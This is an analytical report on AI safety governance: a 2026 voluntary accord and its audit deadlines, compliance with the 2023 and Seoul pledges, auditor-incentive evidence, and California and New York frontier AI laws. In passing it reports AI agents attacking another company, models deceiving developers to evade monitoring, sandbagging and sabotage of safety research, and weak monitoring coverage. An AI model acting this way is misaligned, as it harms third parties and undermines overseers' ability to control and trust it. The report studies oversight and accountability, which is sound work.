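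Within about two weeks of the signing, officials were complaining about delayed notification, although none of the accord's four steps involves telling the government anything. In June Anthropic had promised to report "any malicious activity", but a test model filling in visa forms hardly fits that description. Prompt notification was a sensible demand, and probably more useful to the government than anything in the accord. The demand also suggests how a voluntary accord may grow, with officials adding expectations and companies deciding whether to risk objecting.

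### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The softer phrase "will aim to" appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

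Set against the six questions from the start, the dates answer one fairly well and help a little with two others.

| Question | The accord in September | After 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The six signatories | The same six |
| To do what? | Take four steps | Also announce a roadmap for the controls |
| To what standard? | "Robust" controls | "Minimum internal standards", not yet written |
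| By when? | No dates | 31 December and 31 January, but no date for finishing an audit |
| Who checks? | An external auditor and a board committee | The same, with a date for hiring the auditor |
| What follows a breach? | No stated consequence | No stated consequence |

The clearer deadline matters because in October nobody could have shown that a signatory was late. On 1 January a reporter can call each of the six companies and ask who its auditor is, and a company that has none, or won't say, will look bad. Four of the five commitments are procedures that a company has clearly either followed or not, which makes them easier to check than Anthropic's June promises.

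But a promise to "hire" an auditor is easy to keep. A company could sign a contract on 30 December for an audit that begins in May and ends when both sides agree to end it. The auditor may also arrive a month before there is a standard to audit against. A board committee that meets on 31 January could have to review compliance with a standard the company adopted that day, with no audit to read.

It is also unclear whether the six companies will write one set of minimum standards together or each write their own. The word "internal" suggests that each will write its own. If so, one company might require a human to approve every internet connection during a dangerous test while another only required the connections to be logged, and both would meet the deadline.

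Missing a date carries no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding" but thought the meeting "adds heft" to it. Both descriptions seem right. The pressure on any one company depends largely on what the other five do. A company will face questions if it alone fails to name an auditor on time, but there will be little pressure on latecomers if four of the six are late.

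### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor checks

The companies choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. The published text does not prevent a company from picking the firm that offers the narrowest review, or from replacing one whose report it dislikes.

Each company also sets the standard it is audited against. Auditors are to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a company intends its monitoring system to read one in 20 of the sessions in which its agents work unsupervised, and the system does so, an honest auditor could give it a clean report even though 95% of the sessions went unread. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

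The December statement adds to the confusion by describing the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". Checking whether a company's controls work is a different task from checking whether its models are safe. An accountant with good access to records might be able to check the controls, but checking the models requires people who can get a model to misbehave, and perhaps weeks of computing time.

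The auditor's report goes to the board committee. The companies did not promise to publish it or send it to the government, even though the accord says the four steps will give the public confidence in the technology. A board committee can be a serious check if its members are willing to upset the chief executive. That is harder for directors at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace them.

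Auditors have been among the sharpest critics of the clause. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she welcomes the accord but complains that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In one of her examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. In another, the firm that reviews the controls also helped to design them. An auditor at A-LIGN, a competing firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that credible rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

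Both writers sell audits, and accreditation rules would send them customers and keep out cheaper rivals, so their enthusiasm for such rules should carry less weight. Their diagnosis is harder to dismiss, because people who don't sell audits share it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, warned two weeks before the signing that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people" (CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026)).

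There may also be too few people to do the work. Illinois passed a law earlier in the year requiring audits of AI developers, and *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) criticizes the statute for describing "a profession that does not exist". Desai thinks the job needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models fail, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Few firms have both, and six of the world's richest companies will now be looking for them in the same four weeks.

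### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies pick and pay their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire auditors and submit yearly environmental audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year randomized trial covering 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

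About half the plants carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold payment over a bad report.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
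- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. If every violation they reported was real, they missed about seven in every eight violators. Many of their readings clustered just below the legal limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. The change was modest, but it came entirely from changing the auditors' incentives, as the legal limits stayed the same.

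In an AI version of this system, the task force could assign auditors from an approved list, the six companies could pay into a common fund, and a second team could recheck a sample of the findings. The first two measures would be fairly easy to arrange, and nothing in the accord rules them out. But the trial made all its changes at once, so it doesn't show how much those two would help without the rechecks.

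There are also reasons to expect less from an AI version. The plants cleaned up because their audits went to a regulator that could shut them down. Under the accord, a damning report goes to the company's own board, so even a perfectly honest auditor would solve only part of the problem. The engineers in Gujarat could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney themselves, but there is no comparable measurement for alignment.

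AI auditors' incentives could be better or worse than those in Gujarat. An auditor's reputation would suffer badly if a model it had approved attacked a hospital, because the press would certainly report it, whereas few people read about a polluting factory in Surat. But an auditor in Gujarat that lost one factory could find another. A firm that specializes in frontier models has perhaps six customers, so it would have a strong reason not to offend any of them.

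### What a clean audit can tell a board

Even an auditor with the right incentives is limited by its access and methods. For instance, Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its August risk report, so an auditor who read the full text might find the company's monitoring stronger or weaker than outsiders would guess.

An auditor's reasons can matter more than the verdict. If an auditor concludes that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe mainly because it isn't capable enough, that is reassuring about this model but not about a more capable successor.

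An auditor may also miss a serious problem, and may not know how likely that is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result then cuts the chance to about 1% if the audit catches 90% of such problems, but only to about 5% if it catches half. An auditor who doesn't know which detection rate is right can't tell the board how reassured to be.

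The published text of the accord doesn't specify how much access a company must give its auditor. An auditor with full access could find that the company's monitoring was weak and fulfill its duties by telling only the board committee. If the auditor checked only whether the monitoring was "operating as intended", it might never find the weakness.

### The rollout OpenAI stopped

On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". If developers hold back dangerous models on their own, it matters less that nobody can enforce the accord.

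The halt is some evidence that they do. Stopping a launch is expensive and helps rivals, and there is no public sign that the government ordered this halt. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by six weeks is further evidence. Publicity alone does not easily explain why two of the leading developers held back models within about nine weeks.

OpenAI's decision to stop the rollout is weaker evidence about what a developer does when it feels free to choose. It came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked another company, with a lawsuit pending and Brockman due at the White House the next day. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as a safety concern, and it will presumably decide when the concern has gone. Outsiders don't know what the problem was, so they can't tell whether OpenAI stopped early out of caution or had found something so alarming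 that any company would have stopped.

OpenAI's conduct earlier in the year makes the cautious explanation harder to accept. Duball cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. OpenAI did not yet face a lawsuit over the attack or questions from a task force. It may have learned from the attack. But if scrutiny led to its restraint, that restraint could fade when the scrutiny does, and an auditor whose reports stay with the board would do little to sustain it.

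## The 2023 and 2024 voluntary commitments and how far companies kept them

Before the September 2026 accord, leading AI companies had made two broad sets of safety promises to governments, one at the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither was legally binding, but researchers have had time to check how far companies kept them.

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of voluntary commitments. The White House (2023) announced in September 2023 that eight more companies had joined, and Apple followed in July 2024. The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, including some on watermarks and on research into climate change and cancer.

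At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, 2024). Four more had joined by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. The 2023 and 2024 commitments overlap on security.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
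|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a company's own model) for major releases | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, run an insider-threat programme, store weights securely | "Robust security controls" for unreleased weights |
| Reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to existing bug bounties | Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws |
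| Publication | A report on each significant new model | A safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk |
| Deadline | None | Publish the framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 |

Although the 2023 text has no dates, outsiders can check a few of its commitments, such as having a bug bounty that covers AI systems. They can't tell whether a company keeps its weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

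The 2023 clauses on particular models also applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market. A company could release the world's third-best model without a report and not break its promise. The September version extended the clauses to any model stronger than the company's own previous best.

The Seoul text goes further by committing each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, but the text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold too vague to test falls short of the commitment.

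But the text also lets companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as long as they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company could drop even that promise if it published its reasons.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One indicator is whether the company restricts model weight access to relevant staff. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met; news reports and leaks didn't count.

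Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed 75.6% of the time, which is decent but not strong, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four (13%). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%.

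Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract, but 22.9% according to its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets credit for all three weight-security indicators in the score table but is listed in the text among the 11 companies that scored zero. Either way, most signatories had published nothing to show that they protected their weights as promised.

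The companies may still have protected their weights, because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed and counted silence as failure. A company with an excellent insider-threat programme would get a zero if it disclosed nothing about it, while a company that described a weak programme in a blog post could get a point. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company's public documents, so companies can evidently disclose something without giving much away.

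A score of zero on weight security isn't evidence of a broken promise, because the companies hadn't promised to publish their practices in that area. They had promised to publish reports on their models, so failing to publish them can be a breach. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, and only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the others could reply that their models were never powerful enough for the commitment to cover them.

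The rubric is also generous in places. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking them, worth four points out of 30. A text-only company that earned no other points would have matched Apple's total. The 53% average roughly measures how much signatories disclosed, and probably shouldn't be read as the share of promises they kept.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 Seoul signatories just after the February 2025 deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment and gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

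METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, including some that had signed after the summit (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The number was still 12 in December, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

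Twelve of 20 companies did roughly what they had said they would do, a better record than critics of voluntary pledges might expect. Their published safety frameworks are less impressive. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

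The grading is strict, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because those industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best clause any competitor had written on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall is therefore in measures that at least one AI company had already put in writing.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept, in terms that outsiders could verify. The companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would meet or break the standard. This falls well short of the Seoul text's requirement that people be able to tell when a threshold has been crossed.

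Stelling and colleagues judged only the wording of the companies' frameworks, so a company's score can be better or worse than its conduct warrants. They give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42, the company they ranked third, write its framework.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

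Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it the most capable Gemini model yet, but without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter calling this "a troubling breach of trust", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

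Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Its case depends partly on what counts as a release. Google had called the March version a "preview" and said the detailed report would come with the final version. The lawmakers asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Their definition seems better, because people can misuse a publicly available model even if the company calls it a preview.

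Even on that definition, the texts don't settle whether Google kept its commitment. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the model was almost certainly within the scope of the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised a report on every significant new release but set no deadline for it. Google did publish a report, but three weeks after the launch, which was too late for anyone who wanted to read it before using the model.

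The lawmakers had a stronger case about outside testing. In Seoul, companies promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google had refused to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an August statement, Google said the institute had tested the model, but did not say whether this happened before the release or what the testers found.

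At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four big developers agreed to let the UK government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Other companies also avoided the reporting promise. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That argument is probably correct on the wording of both texts, which means their scope clauses can excuse a company from publishing any safety report on a new model.

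### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found that two companies loosened their frameworks during the study. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to external tests of its safeguards and said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. The final version in August dropped the external tests and said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded on cyber tests. Because the February document was only a draft, xAI could say it had never adopted those thresholds.

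Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 refers to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, so a model that doubled the pace may or may not count. It also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models already on the market.

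According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company clearly justified the changes. They acknowledge that a company might simplify its public document while tightening its internal rules, but outsiders cannot tell whether that has happened.

Anthropic made the biggest retreat. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise of a unilateral pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

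The argument has some force, because if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the public would face nearly the same danger, and a company that spends heavily on safety would lose customers and influence. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic got credit for promising to pause regardless. A company's promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt its business, which is also when the company will most want to withdraw the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers consider the rewrite a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such promises by AI developers as worthless.

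In exchange, Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sections on regular risk reports and external review of those reports, along with an appendix of commitments that relate to what competitors do. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its published version history.

The Seoul text's clause on changes requires only that a company publish its reasons. Anthropic did this when it gave up the most important promise in its framework. xAI and Google DeepMind did not give clear reasons, so they have a weaker defence than Anthropic even though their changes were smaller.

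### How the chemical industry kept a similar promise

The studies of AI pledges cover only companies that signed a pledge or published a framework. Studying companies that made no pledge as well would help show whether pledges change behaviour. King and Lenox included such companies in their study of the American chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

The public's opinion of chemical companies fell sharply after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 their main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members graded their own progress each year, nobody had to verify the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of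 its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

Economists would expect trouble from such a programme for two reasons. One is free-riding, in which a company enjoys a benefit that others pay for. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and each can spend $10 million on safety that improves the industry's reputation, a benefit worth $50 million shared equally among the ten. A company that spends the money gets back only $5 million, so it is better off not spending, whatever the other nine do. If all ten reason this way, each misses the $40 million it would have gained if everyone had spent.

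The other is adverse selection, which happens when a scheme attracts the members its organisers least want. A company with a bad record gains the most from joining, because membership makes it look like the other members. If nobody can check what members do, it can get that benefit without changing its behaviour.

King and Lenox could test this because US law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members at any time. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on how large a spill must be before the law requires a report. The threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so those amounts counted equally.

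They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This way, a plant would not look bad merely for being large or making a dirty product.

The companies that joined polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same lines of business, as adverse selection would predict. Big and well-known companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

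That last result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past. This comparison can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme made members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

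Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The trade association could truthfully have said that pollution fell sharply after its members made their promise, and anyone who looked only at members would have credited the promise for the drop.

The industry responded fairly constructively to the study. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle (2002). The research directly helped improve the programme, according to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

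King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which one scholar judged highly successful. Nuclear plant managers had reason to fear ignoring the industry's own inspectors, because the inspection body twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The best-scoring AI companies were among the first to sign in 2023, and some major developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments, so there is little sign that the worst performers rushed to join. Free-riding seems a closer match. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were among the 16 companies in the Seoul announcement and got the same favourable publicity as the rest, but had published no framework by December 2025. When Google DeepMind judges its models by what competitors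 have released, each company that lowers its standards also makes it easier for the next to do so.

### Did the promises change what companies did?

A company can publish what it promised without acting on it, and it can act for reasons other than the promise. The largest American developers have a fairly good record of publishing what they promised, while many other companies have a poor one.

There is much less evidence about whether companies acted on their commitments, and some of it is discouraging. Google and xAI have published frameworks, yet FAR.AI broke the safeguards of one model from each at little cost in 2026. On the other hand, three of four developers had yet to allow government testing before release in April 2024, but such testing had become fairly routine by 2026.

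The hardest part to establish is whether the promises caused any of this. Companies were already doing some of what they promised before anyone asked them to. Anthropic, for instance, described its red-teaming in 2022, so the July 2023 pledge can't be why it started. Anthropic also delayed its next model in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, so a company can evidently hold back a model without having promised to.

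The Seoul deadline probably had an effect, at least on publication. A few companies had frameworks before the summit, but several others released theirs in the days before the February 2025 deadline, which is hard to explain unless the date mattered to them. The 2023 commitments had no comparable deadline, so their effect can't be checked in the same way.

To find out whether a pledge changed companies' behavior, researchers would need the same measurement for signatories and non-signatories, starting before anyone signed. For example, the share of signatories that restrict access to their weights might rise from 30% before a pledge to 60% a year later, while the share among similar non-signatories rises from 10% to 30%. Researchers who looked only at signatories would attribute the whole 30-point increase to the pledge. Subtracting the non-signatories' 20-point increase gives an estimated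 effect of about ten points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same number of points.

Because companies signed the 2023 commitments in three rounds over a year, researchers could have checked whether each group's security improved after it signed. But companies chose when to sign, and Wang and colleagues measured them only once. Internal documents would also help. For example, a budget request that cited the White House pledge to justify an insider-threat team would be better evidence than blog posts.

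King and Lenox had the emissions data because Congress required every plant above a certain size to report it. A similar rule for AI might require every large developer to report how many employees can copy its model weights and how many days it took to fix each serious jailbreak. These numbers would be incomplete, and a company could improve them without becoming much safer, but they would let researchers compare companies before and after the next voluntary commitment.

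### When a promise becomes a law

Voluntary promises might be worth making even if many companies break them, because they can show lawmakers what to require. The White House said in 2023 that its commitments were "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. According to GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. As with the accord's audits, a company that has published a framework can't easily call such frameworks unworkable, and legislators can compare 12 published frameworks to see which clauses some companies can accept.

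This is probably the best argument for the pledges, but lawmakers might have passed similar laws anyway, since public concern about AI was rising throughout the period. A law based on company frameworks may also be as vague as they are.

A promise can also take the place of a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing, and a legislature that believes the problem is being handled has less reason to act. Anthropic's experience suggests the danger of waiting too long to legislate. In 2023 the company hoped that others would come to agree on the risks. When neither that agreement nor effective regulation arrived, it gave up the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep.

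## Laws that hold developers to their own safety plans: California, New York and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties for those that don't. The framework sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and the law leaves most of the content to the developer. Before the law took effect, companies published and rewrote these documents more or less as they liked. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a stricter one that also lets officials decide that a plan isn't good enough.

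Brookings, a think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to convert "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into accountability that officials can enforce. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". Developers choose the safety measures because they know their models better than legislators do, and the state checks that they carry them out. According to a California Assembly analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that set its own substantive limits.

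### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A start-up with less revenue that trained an equally large model would still have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

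A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require an outside assessment. Even a company that wrote only "we will consider outside assessors case by case" would arguably meet the requirement to describe its approach to using them.

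The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that could do no more than help thieves steal $100 million from a bank would fall below the threshold.

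SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary by the time it releases each model, covering the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Nobody in the state government has to read or approve the summary before the release. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These include models that a company uses but doesn't sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2 in August.

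Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a later California Assembly analysis. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue. The law doesn't say how to count violations. If a developer launches a model without a safeguard that its framework requires and leaves it on sale for 90 days, the state might count one violation or 90.

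SB 53 does more to establish who checks a developer's compliance than either Anthropic's June letter or the September accord. Employees who manage the most serious risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the developer may not punish them for it. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A safety engineer who knows that the company skipped a test is probably the best source the state could have, since the published summary would not show the omission. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, although contractors may see some of the same problems.

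### The incidents a developer must report

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. This requirement is much firmer than Anthropic's promise to tell the federal government about "any malicious activity". But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

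OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July shows how much this leaves out. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to events that cause harm, and nobody seems to have been hurt in the attack. Unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deceiving their developer, OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report it. The narrower categories spare the state many trivial reports, but officials may not hear about a near miss until a worse version of it has injured someone.

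In August OpenAI said that the law should go further, though it had lobbied against it the year before. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought that the request might be partly sincere, but that stricter rules could also slow down OpenAI's competitors. Neither possibility is a reason to keep the definition as it is.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She complained in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

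The final version of the RAISE Act is close to California's law. Large developers must publish frameworks and "adhere to" them, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk, and the revenue threshold is the same $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a repeat offender is three times California's, but still very little for a company of this size. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

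*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. This is the difference from California's law most likely to matter, because California's Attorney General mostly has to take a framework as the developer wrote it. If New York's office reads its powers broadly, it could specify how precise a threshold must be, or what a risk summary has to contain. Companies that sell in both states would probably write one framework that satisfies the stricter state. Much depends on whether the office's staff know enough about frontier models to recognize when a well-written plan isn't serious.

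### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories a year earlier, alleged that this rating required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place.

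*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the missing safeguards as meant to stop a model from misbehaving on its own, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did apply other safeguards, but these deal with misuse by users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to send suspicious ones to a weaker model.

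OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, it said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, so on its reading the safeguards did not apply.

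If high cyber capability alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework. If the framework also requires autonomy, the accusation depends on how autonomous the model was.

The first route depends on how a court would read the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which here is OpenAI. But they also hesitate to punish anyone under a rule that didn't give fair notice, and OpenAI could argue that it shouldn't be penalized for choosing one of two reasonable readings. It is hard to say which principle a court would follow, because courts have rarely had to apply either to a rule that a defendant wrote for itself.

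On the second route, OpenAI's evidence was weak by its own account. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* also advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". This isn't quite the same as long-range autonomy, since a person can steer the model during such tasks, but it makes the company's position more awkward.

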